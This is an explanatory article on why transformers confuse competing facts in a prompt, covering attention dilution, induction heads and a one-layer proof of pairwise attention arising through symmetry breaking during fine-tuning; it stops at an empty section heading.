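# Why transformers confuse competing facts in a prompt

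## What goes wrong when a prompt holds several facts

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other large language models. It predicts how a text, called the prompt, continues. Many of its uses depend on facts that appear only in the prompt, such as a patient's latest blood pressure or the name on an order. When a prompt contains several facts of the same form, the model has to return the one the question is about, but sometimes it returns something else.

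*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" to study how language models keep facts like these apart. The prompt contains two subject-answer pairs, Pete with jam and Ann with pie. The right answer is Ann. The Pete-jam pair is a distractor because it has the right form but does not answer the question.

A model can go wrong here by answering "Pete", which belongs to the other pair.

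A model can also return an older value of the right item. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a medical record with a blood pressure of 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model asked for the current reading may return 120 or 128, an error that psychologists call proactive interference when it occurs in human memory. All three readings belong to the same item, so the model also has to use their order to pick the latest one.

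A third source of wrong answers is the model's own weights, the numbers adjusted during training that store what the model has memorised. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested prompts that state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. Some models answer "London" and some "Warsaw". Which answer is wrong depends on the use. A prompt that reports last week's election should override what the model memorised a year ago, but a false statement planted in a document should not.

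Finally, a model may have no preference among the candidates. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave models two premises, that A is the father of B and that B is the father of C, which together imply that A is the grandfather of C. Three pretrained models with seven or eight billion parameters could draw this conclusion. When the prompt also described a second, unrelated family, they guessed about evenly between the two grandchildren. A single wrong guess looks the same as an answer taken from the wrong pair, so telling them apart requires running many trials or checking the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate.

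### Recall from the prompt and recall from the weights

In the jam and pie example, the model only has to find the right word in the prompt, a task called in-context recall. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2025) define its simplest form in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*: if the prompt contains *a* followed by *b*, and later ends in *a*, the model should output *b*.

In-context factual recall is a different task, in which the answer does not appear in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then gives Marie Curie alone. To answer "Poland", the model has to infer from the example pairs that the relation is nationality, then retrieve Curie's nationality from its weights.

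A transformer can know several facts about a subject and still fail to infer from a prompt's examples which one to supply. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) call this task contextual recall. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, they trained a small transformer on artificial texts about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. The model learned the attributes and could supply them in texts like those it had trained on, but it scored close to zero when given only example pairs, in the style of "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon". It learned the task only after further training on prompts where it had to infer the attribute from the examples. That training used half of the subjects, and the skill carried over to the other half.

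Pairing matters in this task too, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. In it, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston, and Bob was born in Chicago and worked in San Francisco. The prompt pairs Jack with Boston and Alice with New York, then gives Bob. Both pairs match people with their birthplaces, so the answer is Chicago. But a model that registers the two people and the two cities, but not which person goes with which city, can't distinguish birthplace from workplace and so has no basis for choosing Chicago over San Francisco.

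### How a transformer moves information

A transformer divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned for that token during training. A stack of layers updates the vector at every position, and the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes each layer as two parts that write to a shared residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Attention, which moves information between positions, adds its output to this vector. The feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time, then takes the sum as input and adds its own output. A residual connection carries the old vector past each part, so that the new output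 is added to it instead of replacing it. The vector at the last position can therefore hold both the subject of the question and something retrieved from elsewhere, added together.

Attention works through three vectors that the model computes at each position by multiplying the residual stream with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the model compares the query at i with the key at every position j that it can draw on:

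score(i, j) = (query at i · key at j) / √d

Here the dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and d is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, shares between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all positions k

The output at i is the average of all the values, weighted by these weights. Each position therefore contributes its value, in an amount that depends on its key. A layer usually runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. In language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so in the example prompt "pie" can receive information from "Ann", but not the reverse.

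The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. This can be seen as a memory in which the first matrix compares the vector with many learned patterns, and the second adds a learned output for each pattern that matches. Huang and colleagues construct such a memory for triplets of subject, relation and answer. Given the sum of the embeddings for any two members of a triplet, it produces an output that identifies the third, so "Marie Curie" plus "nationality" gives "Poland". Chen and colleagues found that in trained models, feed-forward layers tend to learn fixed associations, such as "the" after "to", while attention does most of the retrieval from the prompt. The division is not strict, and some studies have also located facts in attention layers.

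Attention heads in different layers can combine into an induction head, the standard mechanism for simple in-context recall. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael". In an early layer, a head at the position of "Jordan" attends to the previous token and writes the equivalent of "came after Michael" into the residual stream. In a later layer, a head at the second "Michael" has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Jordan" and copies it, which makes "Jordan" the likely next word. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are necessary because, before the early head writes this information, "Jordan" and the second "Michael"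 have nothing in common for a query and a key to match on.

If the text also mentions Michael Jackson, both surnames are marked as coming after "Michael", so an induction head's match alone does not determine which one to predict. An induction head also does not answer "Who loves pie?", because "Ann" comes before "pie", not after it. Language models handle such questions using other links between the members of a pair, including abstract tags called binding IDs.

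### How rivals dilute attention

Even when nothing is ambiguous, the number of pairs has an effect. Suppose that a prompt holds K pairs and that the right pair's attention score exceeds the score of each of the K − 1 rivals by m. Ignoring all other tokens, the softmax formula gives the right pair the weight

e^m / (e^m + K − 1)

For m = 3, e^m is about 20.1. With 2 pairs, the right pair's weight is 20.1/21.1, or about 0.95. With 20 pairs, it is 20.1/39.1, or about 0.51. The right pair still matches the question just as well, but the other 19 pairs get about 0.026 each, which adds up to almost half of the total weight.

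In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version and call the effect score dilution. If n rivals score within a margin m of the right item, the right item's weight is at most 1/(1 + n·e^(−m)). The margin has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rivals to keep the weight constant. In the example, restoring the weight to 0.95 with 20 pairs requires raising m from 3 to about 5.9.

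The calculation leaves out the many other tokens in a real prompt. Measurements in *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) suggest that this simplification is tolerable, at least when there are few close rivals. In the heads that retrieve information from long texts, a token from a hard distractor added on average about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token from an easy one. The ratio was near 3,000 when few of the distractors were hard and about 60 when 90% of them were.

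Dilution alone does not explain much. With an attention weight of 0.51, the right pair still has twenty times the weight of any other pair, so a model that outputs the most likely answer may well be correct. But dilution weakens the signal, which leaves later layers more exposed to noise and to whatever the model's trained weights supply. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this cumulative effect from the case where one distractor outscores the right item.

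The same formula covers that case and the tie. With two pairs, each gets a weight of 0.5 at m = 0, while the right pair gets 0.27 at m = −1, where the rival leads. Doubling all the scores sharpens attention. Among 20 pairs, a right pair that led by 3 then goes from 0.51 to 0.96, so sharper attention largely fixes dilution. However, the tie stays at 0.5, and the wrong match gets worse, with the right pair that trailed by 1 dropping from 0.27 to 0.12. Most of the studies described below concern ties and wrong matches, which are caused by what the queries and keys contain and not by how many pairs there are.

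### What each kind of study can establish

A mathematical proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, and it can explain why training reaches a particular solution. Huang and colleagues prove that training leads a transformer with one layer and one attention head to in-context factual recall with at least 99% accuracy. They built the transformer's feed-forward memory by hand, held it fixed, and trained only the part of attention that depends on token positions. They name the constructed memory and the simplified architecture as the main limitation. A proof like this shows that a mechanism works and that training can produce it under the stated conditions, but experiments are needed to determine whether a commercial model contains the same mechanism.

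Studying small transformers trained from scratch requires fewer assumptions, and researchers can trace nearly everything that happens inside them. The one that Guo and colleagues trained has three layers with one head each, a vocabulary of 30 tokens and prompts of 23 tokens. They followed its attention throughout training and found that it did not learn the method that earlier theoretical work had proposed, which needs fewer layers. A small model can therefore help correct theory, but it can also mislead, because its data are artificial and a large model may solve the same task differently. To check for this, Guo and colleagues tested a prediction from the small model on larger pretrained ones. Their small model provides little evidence about conflicts with memorised facts, since bypassing all its feed-forward layers barely changed its accuracy.

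Interventions test causes inside an existing model. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy an internal vector (an activation) from one run into the other. Suppose one prompt asks who loves pie and the other who loves jam. If copying the vector at the last position from the jam run into the pie run changes the answer from "Ann" to "Pete", that vector carried information that determines the answer. The information could be the clause's place in the list, the word "jam" or the name "Pete", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed their pairs of prompts to make each possibility produce a different answer. A cruder intervention is to switch components off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences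 no better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect, which ties the loss to induction heads in particular. Interventions rarely account for everything, because models often have several routes to the same output. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, the set of components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour.

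A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations. If a probe finds "Ann" in the activations on trials where the model answers "Pete", the right answer was present inside the model but did not reach the output. This rules out the explanation that the model never encoded the fact. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may not use the information a probe finds, and that a probe can miss information that is present. They recommend treating probe results as hypotheses to test with interventions.

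Behavioural tests examine only inputs and outputs. Because they are inexpensive and work on commercial models whose internals are closed, they give the best picture of how common an error is and how it changes with the number of pairs. However, they do not identify the mechanism. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared 39 models and found in every one that earlier values disrupted the recall of later values more than the reverse, but it does not establish whether the architecture or the training is responsible. The results can also depend heavily on wording. When Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models, changing only the form of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. Qwen3-14B was one of the models with a shift that large, when a plain question was replaced with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". A failure rate measured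 with a single template may therefore reflect the template as much as the model.

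## A proof for a one-layer transformer: equal attention leaves two relations tied

Inferring a relation from examples, as with Jack, Alice and Bob, depends on registering which person goes with which city. Huang and colleagues formalise this observation by analysing a one-layer transformer small enough to write down in full. They show that training first brings it to a state where equal attention leaves two relations exactly tied, and they prove that a small random change to its weights then lets it learn the task.

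### The task and the model

Every prompt in their main analysis has six tokens in a fixed order:

s1, a1, s2, a2, s3, end

The first four tokens are two example subjects, each followed by its answer. The question is about the subject s3, and the end token marks where the model must respond. The model's memory contains a relation, such as "born in", that links s1 to a1 and s2 to a2. The model must output this relation first and then a3, the relation's answer for s3. The first output is harder because the relation appears nowhere in the prompt.

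Every subject, answer and relation has an embedding of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The dot product of an embedding with itself is therefore 1, and with any other it is 0. A single attention head at the end token averages the six embeddings of the prompt, using attention weights v1 to v6:

x = v1·s1 + v2·a1 + v3·s2 + v4·a2 + v5·s3 + v6·end

The weights come from a softmax over six trainable numbers, one for each position, so the model applies the same six weights to every prompt.

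The vector x then enters the hand-built feed-forward memory. For every possible combination of a subject s and an answer a, the memory has a unit that compares x with the sum of their two embeddings. The result is the attention weight on s plus the attention weight on a, where a token that is absent from the prompt counts as zero. The unit squares this number and adds it to the score of every relation that links s to a. (Other units do the same job for retrieving answers and subjects.) If r(s) stands for the answer that relation r gives for s, then

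score(r) = sum over all subjects s of (weight on s + weight on r(s))²

The squaring is what makes the memory sensitive to pairs. Without it, every relation would add up the same weights and get the same total. With it, a subject of weight p and an answer of weight q contribute (p + q)² = p² + q² + 2pq if the relation links them, but only p² + q² if it does not. Multiplying out the squares gives a simpler form:

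score(r) = C + 2 × (sum of subject weight × answer weight, over the combinations in the prompt that r links)

C is the sum of the squares of v1 to v5 and is the same for every relation. Finally, the model divides the scores by a temperature T and applies a softmax to turn them into probabilities. With a smaller T, the same difference in scores gives a more confident prediction.

### Six relations for three subjects

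The smallest version of the task has three subjects and three answers, and the memory holds all six ways to match them one to one. The last column of this table lists the products that count towards each relation's score.

| Relation | s1 | s2 | s3 | Type | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a1 | a2 | a3 | correct | v1v2 + v3v4 |
| r2 | a2 | a1 | a3 | confusing | v1v4 + v3v2 |
| r3 | a1 | a3 | a2 | mismatched | v1v2 + v5v4 |
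| r4 | a2 | a3 | a1 | mismatched | v1v4 + v5v2 |
| r5 | a3 | a1 | a2 | mismatched | v3v2 + v5v4 |
| r6 | a3 | a2 | a1 | mismatched | v3v4 + v5v2 |

The confusing relation r2 links each example subject to the other example subject's answer. The mismatched relations r3 to r6 each link s3 to one of the example answers and also fit one other combination in the prompt. For instance, r3 fits the first example pair but makes a2 the answer for s3.

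Subtracting the score of the confusing relation from that of the correct one gives

score(r1) − score(r2) = 2(v1v2 + v3v4 − v1v4 − v3v2) = 2(v1 − v3)(v2 − v4)

The product is zero whenever the two pairs get equal attention. If the model gives more attention to s1 than to s2, the product is still zero when a1 and a2 get equal attention. It is negative when a2 gets more attention than a1, and the model then favors the confusing relation.

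The tie is already in the vector x. When v1 = v3 and v2 = v4, the prompts "Jack, Boston, Alice, New York, Bob" and "Jack, New York, Alice, Boston, Bob" produce the same x, so no later step in the memory can separate them. Lowering the temperature doesn't break the tie either.

With only three answers, r1 and r2 both give a3 for s3, so a model that used the confusing relation would still give the right answer. The confusion affects the answer only in larger sets, where the two relations can give different answers for s3, as birthplace and workplace do for Bob.

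### From a uniform start to a saddle point

Training adjusts the six attention parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is −log p(r1), where p(r1) is the probability the model gives the correct relation. At the start, all six attention weights are 1/6 and all six relations score 0.25, so each relation has probability 1/6 and the loss is log 6, or about 1.79.

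The first steps lower the attention on s3 and raise the attention on s1 and s2. The table shows why. The weight v5 appears only in the products of the mismatched relations, so reducing it lowers their scores relative to r1. Attention on the end token contributes to no relation at all, and it disappears too. Huang and colleagues prove that this first stage converges to the weights

(1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0)

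At this point r1 and r2 both score 0.5, while the four mismatched relations score 0.375. (These numbers, and those in the worked examples below, are calculated from the paper's scores.) At a low temperature, r1 and r2 each have a probability of about 0.5, and the loss is close to log 2, or 0.69. The scores link the answers a1 and a2 to s1 and s2, but don't determine which answer belongs to which.

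Gradient descent alone cannot break the tie from this start. If v1 equals v3 and v2 equals v4, the loss has the same slope for v1 as for v3, and for v2 as for v4. Each pair therefore receives equal updates and stays equal at every step.

The weights have reached a saddle point, which *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) defines as a point where the slope of the loss is zero but which is not a local minimum. Let d be v1 − v3, the difference in attention between the two subjects, and let e be v2 − v4, the difference between the two answers. The lead of r1 over r2 is then 2de. When d and e are both zero, changing only one of them leaves the lead at zero, so the slope of the loss is zero. But if both rise or both fall, the lead becomes positive and the loss drops, so the point is not a local minimum. If one rises and the other falls, the loss increases, which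 gives the surface its saddle shape.

### How a small random change breaks the tie

At the start of the second stage, the training algorithm adds a small random perturbation to the attention parameters and then continues gradient descent. Near the saddle point, gradient descent changes each of the two differences, d and e, in proportion to the other, so their sum grows exponentially and the gap between them shrinks.

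For example, a perturbation might leave d at 0.003 and e at −0.001. The model then gives slightly more attention to the first subject than to the second, but slightly less to the first answer than to the second, so it very slightly favours the confusing relation. The sum of d and e is 0.002 and the gap between them is 0.004. By the time the sum has grown tenfold to 0.02, the gap has shrunk about tenfold to 0.0004, which makes d 0.0102 and e 0.0098. The first subject and first answer now both get more attention than the second subject and second answer, so the model favours the correct relation.

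This is the symmetry breaking. If the sum had started negative, the model would have ended up favouring the second pair, which works just as well. The loss function treats the two pairs alike, but any solution with a low loss has to favour one of them, and which one is a matter of chance. The term "symmetry breaking" has other meanings in work on transformers. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (Zuo and Guerzhoy, 2024) uses it for the mechanisms that make token order matter. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) uses it for added biases that remove redundant rotations inside attention heads. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) uses it for heads too small to respect a symmetry that the task has.

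The perturbation fails only if d and e almost exactly cancel. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Around a saddle point where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck form a thin band, and a random perturbation is very unlikely to land in it. Huang and colleagues apply this result to their saddle point, where they calculate a second derivative of about −1/(8T) in the direction that favours one pair. So, with high probability, the loss soon falls by an amount on the order of T³. At a low enough temperature, this takes the loss below log 2, which means that r1 has more than half of the total probability.

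A random starting point would also break the exact symmetry, and gradient descent from such a point almost always leaves a saddle eventually, but this can take a long time. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, prove that for some fairly natural functions and random starting points, plain gradient descent needs exponentially many steps, while the perturbed version needs only polynomially many. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that the six weights in this model would be slow to escape from a random start. But it explains why a proof about training time would include the perturbation rather than rely on a lucky start.

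### Why both pairs still need some attention

Once r1 is ahead, training pulls the two weights within each pair together. For a fixed total amount of attention on each pair, the product (v1 − v3)(v2 − v4) is largest when each subject has the same weight as its own answer. Huang and colleagues prove that the ratios v1/v2 and v3/v4 both converge to 1, so the final weights have the form

(a, a, 1/2 − a, 1/2 − a, 0, 0), where a is not 1/4

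They call this pairwise attention. One pair gets more than the other, and the members of each pair get equal shares.

The following calculation uses a temperature of 0.01 and leaves out v5 and v6, which are zero in every row except the first.

| Weights v1, v2, v3, v4 | Score of r1 | Score of r2 | Score of r3 | Probability of r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 each (also v5 and v6) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.17 |
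| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.99 |
| 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.389 | 0.004 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

Changing the attention weights from equal to a two-to-one ratio raises the probability of the correct relation from about 0.50 to 0.99. In the fourth row, the weights are just as unequal, but the subject and answer with the larger weights come from different pairs, and the model assigns a high probability to the confusing relation.

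In the last row, all the attention is on the first pair. The confusing relation is now far behind, but r1 ties with r3 because both link s1 to a1 and the model no longer attends to the pair that would separate them. When v5 is zero, r1 leads r3 by 2v3v4, and this lead shrinks as attention moves away from the second pair. Unequal attention therefore helps only while the model still attends to both pairs.

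At very low temperatures, the best weights maximize the smallest lead. The lead over the confusing relation is 2(2a − 1/2)² and the lead over r3 is 2(1/2 − a)². When the first pair is the heavier one, these are equal at a = 1/3, so the third row is also the best choice. The paper's appendix gives a slightly different limit, with a smaller weight of about 0.155 instead of 0.167, because some of its formulas for the leads do not match its table of scores. The argument that there is a single best solution works with either value.

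The leads are small, so the benefit depends on the temperature. At T = 0.05, the same two-to-one weights give r1 a probability of only 0.57, compared with 0.43 at the saddle point. The correct relation is still the most likely, but a model that sampled from these probabilities would often get it wrong.

In this solution, the memory receives one sum of embeddings with no record of their positions. It can still match s1 with a1 because both have twice the weight of s2 and a2 in that sum. The difference in weights provides a very simple form of binding, the internal link between a subject and its answer.

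### What the theorems state

Theorem 2, one of Huang and colleagues' three main theorems, covers three subjects and six relations. For any failure probability δ, training at a low enough temperature reaches the best possible weights with probability at least 1 − δ, and these weights show the pairwise pattern. The theorem assumes that step sizes are proportional to T² and that both stages of training run until they converge. The choice of training prompts makes no difference here because every prompt produces the same gradient.

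Theorem 3 extends the result on the first output to n subjects and n answers, for any n of at least 3. The temperature has to be below a constant divided by log n. Training takes one large step in the first stage and on the order of (1/T)·log(1/T) steps in the second. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model then picks the relation with at least 99.9% accuracy across all possible prompts, including those it didn't train on.

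The proof of Theorem 3 follows the same two stages, but the weights move much less. After the first stage, they are still close to 1/6. The model is then almost always right on prompts for which the memory holds no confusing relation, and right about half the time on the rest. In the second stage, one pair gains a little more attention than the other, though the weights don't reach the exact pairwise pattern. The low temperature amplifies this small difference into a confident prediction.

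The number of training prompts required is polynomial in 1/T, so it grows only as a power of log n. The proof uses a little more than (1/T)³ prompts. Going from a thousand subjects to a million doubles log n, which multiplies the required number by about eight, ignoring smaller factors. Fine-tuning needs so few prompts because the memory already contains the facts, and training only has to find six attention weights that work for every prompt.

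Theorem 1, the 99% guarantee for the whole task, combines Theorem 3 with a result about the second output. The second output is easier, and the model already gets it right after the first stage.

The scope of Theorem 3 depends on two conditions on the stored facts. First, any two subject-answer pairs fit at most one stored relation, so the two examples determine the right one. Second, at least a constant share of prompts has a confusing relation, and at least the same share has a mismatched one. The second condition makes the task harder. If no prompt had a confusing relation, the weights at the saddle point would already give perfect accuracy, and if there were no mismatched relations either, even the uniform starting weights would give perfect accuracy.

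As the number of subjects grows, this second condition can keep holding only if the number of relations grows with it. For a given correct relation and subject s1, each other stored relation can swap the answers of s1 and s2 for at most one choice of s2. With n subjects and R one-to-one relations, at most (R − 1)/(n − 1) of randomly drawn prompts can therefore have a confusing relation. For 1,000 subjects and 50 relations, that is less than 5%.

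A language model stores facts about far more people and places than it has kinds of relation, so by this count, most prompts would probably not need symmetry breaking. But real relations are rarely one to one. Many people share a birthplace, for example, which makes accidental swaps more common than the count implies. The theorem does not address how often confusing relations occur in realistic prompts, which would have to be measured.

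### Experiments with the same small model

Huang and colleagues also trained the model on computer-generated facts, with each relation a random one-to-one matching of subjects to answers. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. The model often needed only 8 training prompts to learn the first output. The second output was correct in every setting and with every seed.

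They then looked at the attention weights after training with 8 subjects, 8 answers and 64 relations. The pairwise pattern appeared as predicted. It also appeared with 512 relations and three example pairs per prompt instead of two, a case the proof does not cover. Theorem 3 requires that two pairs fit no more than one relation, which limits eight subjects to at most 8 × 7 = 56 relations, so both runs fall outside its conditions. The pattern is thus somewhat more general than the theorem.

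Huang and colleagues also replaced the hand-built memory, the most artificial part of the set-up, with a learned one. They pretrained the whole transformer to predict one member of a stored triplet from the other two, then froze the learned memory and fine-tuned the attention layer on the recall task. The pairwise pattern emerged again, with two example pairs and with three. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on exactly how the memory is constructed. But the facts were still random matchings over eight subjects, and the architecture was still one attention head followed by one feed-forward layer.

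### What the simplifications leave out

In the proof, attention depends on position alone. The model learns a rule like "give the first pair twice the weight of the second", which works only for prompts with the same layout. In an ordinary transformer, queries and keys also depend on the tokens, so the model has other ways to tell pairs apart.

The analysis also masks part of the output, so the model can output only a relation in the first step and only an answer in the second. This probably makes little difference to the first step in the three-subject case, because at the saddle point every subject and every answer scores 0.125, well below the 0.5 of the two leading relations.

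A more important simplification is that, for each prompt, the training data give the correct relation as the target for the model's first output. Ordinary text that lists people and cities seldom includes the word "birthplace" before the next city. Without the relation as an intermediate output, the one-layer model could not exceed one-third accuracy in the three-subject case.

Vasudeva and colleagues analyse fine-tuning on final answers alone, without relation labels, but their task does not contain the tie. Each attribute in their data has its own set of values, so a country can never be mistaken for a year of construction. The kind of answer in the examples therefore identifies the relation, regardless of which subject each answer belongs to.

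The proof constructs a one-layer solution with two attention heads and no feed-forward memory. One head spreads its attention equally over the example answers and adds 1 to the score of every value of the same kind. The other attends to the subject of the question and subtracts 1 from the score of every value that does not belong to that subject. If the examples are countries and the subject is the Parthenon, Greece scores 1, Italy and the year the Parthenon was built both score 0, and the years other buildings were built score −1.

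Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, fine-tuning reaches a close equivalent of this solution within one or two gradient steps per weight matrix. The model must already know the facts, and every attribute value must occur during fine-tuning, though not every subject has to. Equal attention to all the examples is already the right solution, so no perturbation is needed.

They also tested whether a trained two-layer model represents which kind of answer a prompt calls for. They averaged the second layer's attention output over many prompts about one attribute, then did the same for a second attribute. On prompts about the first attribute, they replaced this output with a mixture of the two averages. As the second attribute's share of the mixture grew, the model's prediction shifted towards the subject's value for that attribute. The model had therefore combined the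 examples in the prompt into a single vector that represents the relation and influences the answer.

The two-head construction would not solve the problem of Jack, Alice and Bob. Boston and New York are both cities, so the first head would add 1 to the score of every city, regardless of which person each example city belonged to. The second head would not change the scores of the cities linked to Bob, so Chicago and San Francisco would be tied at 1.

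## How the residual connection joins the relation to the retrieved subject

Once the one-layer transformer has output a relation, it still has to answer the question. Huang and colleagues treat this as a second step, in which the relation r joins the end of the prompt as a seventh token:

s1, a1, s2, a2, s3, end, r

The model now has to output a3, the answer that r gives for s3. It computes this output at the position of r. There, the residual connection passes on the embedding of r, the attention head adds a weighted average of all seven embeddings, and the feed-forward memory receives the sum. If all the attention is on s3, the memory receives r + s3, which is enough to retrieve a3. In the first step, the residual connection carried the end token, which matches nothing in the memory.

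### How the memory scores the answers

For every combination of a subject s and an answer a, the memory has a unit that compares the input with a sum of embeddings: that of s, plus those of all relations that link s to a. The unit squares the result and adds it to the score of a. Suppose that the input contains an amount h of the relation r, and amounts w1, w2 and w3 of the three subjects. Then

score(a1) = (w1 + h)² + w2² + w3²

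score(a3) = w1² + w2² + (w3 + h)²

Multiplying out the squares and subtracting leaves

score(a3) − score(a1) = 2h(w3 − w1)

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which Jack was born in Boston, Alice in New York and Bob in Chicago. The question is about Bob and the relation is "born in".

| Input to the memory | Boston | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, all attention on Bob | 2 | 2 | 4 |
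| Relation, all attention on Jack | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Relation, attention split evenly between Jack and Bob | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| No relation, all attention on Bob | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is what the model should do. (One passage in the paper's appendix gives the rival answers a score of 1 in this case. The construction gives 2, in line with formulas later in the appendix, and the right answer wins either way.)

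In the second row, the model attends to the wrong person and retrieves that person's correct birthplace, Boston, from its memory. Boston also appears in the prompt, but the model does not copy it from there. The units that score answers do not respond to the embeddings of answers, so attention to the word "Boston" has no effect on them.

If the model attends equally to two subjects, their answers tie, as in the third row. If the input contains no relation, h is zero and every answer gets the same score, wherever the model attends. This happens in the first step, before the model has output a relation. It explains the one-third limit on answering in a single step, which Huang and colleagues prove as Lemma 4. For n answers, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/n.

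In this model, the wrong answer can therefore show which step failed. If the model picks the confusing relation in the first step and then attends to Bob, it returns San Francisco, where Bob worked. If it picks the right relation but attends to Jack, it returns Boston. A language model may mix the two steps, so its errors may not show which one failed.

### Learning to attend to the right subject

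At the start of training, each of the seven tokens has an attention weight of 1/7, so the answers for the three subjects are tied. Training breaks this tie without the random perturbation that the tie between relations needs. The target is always the answer for s3, the subject in the fifth position, so more attention to s3 lowers the loss and more attention to s1 or s2 raises it. The first gradient step puts s3 ahead of every other token in the attention parameters, and Huang and colleagues prove that later steps never reduce this lead.

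The lead can be small, since the proof guarantees only that the difference in attention between s3 and the other subjects is on the order of √T·log(1/T), where T is the temperature. Dividing the scores by T turns this small difference into a confident prediction. Lemma 2 states that, from the end of the first training stage onwards, the probability of a wrong answer given the correct relation shrinks faster than exp(−1/√T) as T falls. This fits the experiments, where the second output was always correct.

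When Huang and colleagues replaced the hand-built memory with a learned one, the model also gave some attention to the end token in the second step. They suggest that this balances the amount of s3 against the amount of r. The residual connection always supplies r in full, and the attention weights must sum to 1, so attending to the end token, which carries no information, reduces the amount of s3 without adding anything else. The hand-built memory would not benefit from this, because less attention to s3 only reduces the right answer's lead. A learned memory might work best with a different ratio of subject to relation, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

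### Supplying the relation without a residual connection

The model can also attend to the relation token. If q is the attention weight on that token, h is 1 + q with the residual connection and q without it. So the model could still answer without the connection, but a single head would have to divide its attention between the subject and the relation. The best division is half each, which gives the right answer a lead of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With the connection, the lead can reach 2.

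With three answers and a temperature of 0.25, a lead of 2 gives the right answer a probability above 0.999, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 0.79. Dividing the temperature by four would raise the second probability to match the first. The residual connection therefore makes this kind of recall more reliable but isn't strictly necessary.

A model with more heads can use attention to fetch both the subject and the relation. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, construct a one-layer transformer in which some heads fetch the subject, others fetch the relation, and the memory receives their sum. Each head has its own attention weights, so the subject and the relation do not compete for attention. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, a theoretical paper from 2025, analyses a case where the model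 retrieves a vector for the task instead of the subject, and adds it to its representation of the subject.

Experiments that remove residual connections from small models have mostly shown how much training depends on them. Zuo and Guerzhoy trained six-layer models to add three-digit numbers, with five runs for each set-up. In models with positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the prompt, average accuracy stayed above 99.5% when they removed the residual connections from any one layer. When they removed them from layers 4 and 5, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 99.98% across runs. When they removed them from three consecutive layers, no run reached 1%. Zuo and Guerzhoy suspected that the connections preserve information about token positions, but could not separate this from their effect on training.

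Cutting the residual path completely also made training worse in the larger, 150-million-parameter models in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026), so the experiments only weakened it. In the first experiments in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026), models missing the residual connections around just one part, either attention or feed-forward, did as badly as models missing both. In later experiments with 10-million-parameter models, however, some variants that kept only the connections around attention reached a lower loss.

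Residual connections also give the training signal a direct route to early layers. A model trained without them may fail because it lacks this route, so its failure does not show that a trained model uses the connection to carry a relation. A better test would be to block only that connection in a model that has already learned the task.

### When every relation has its own answers

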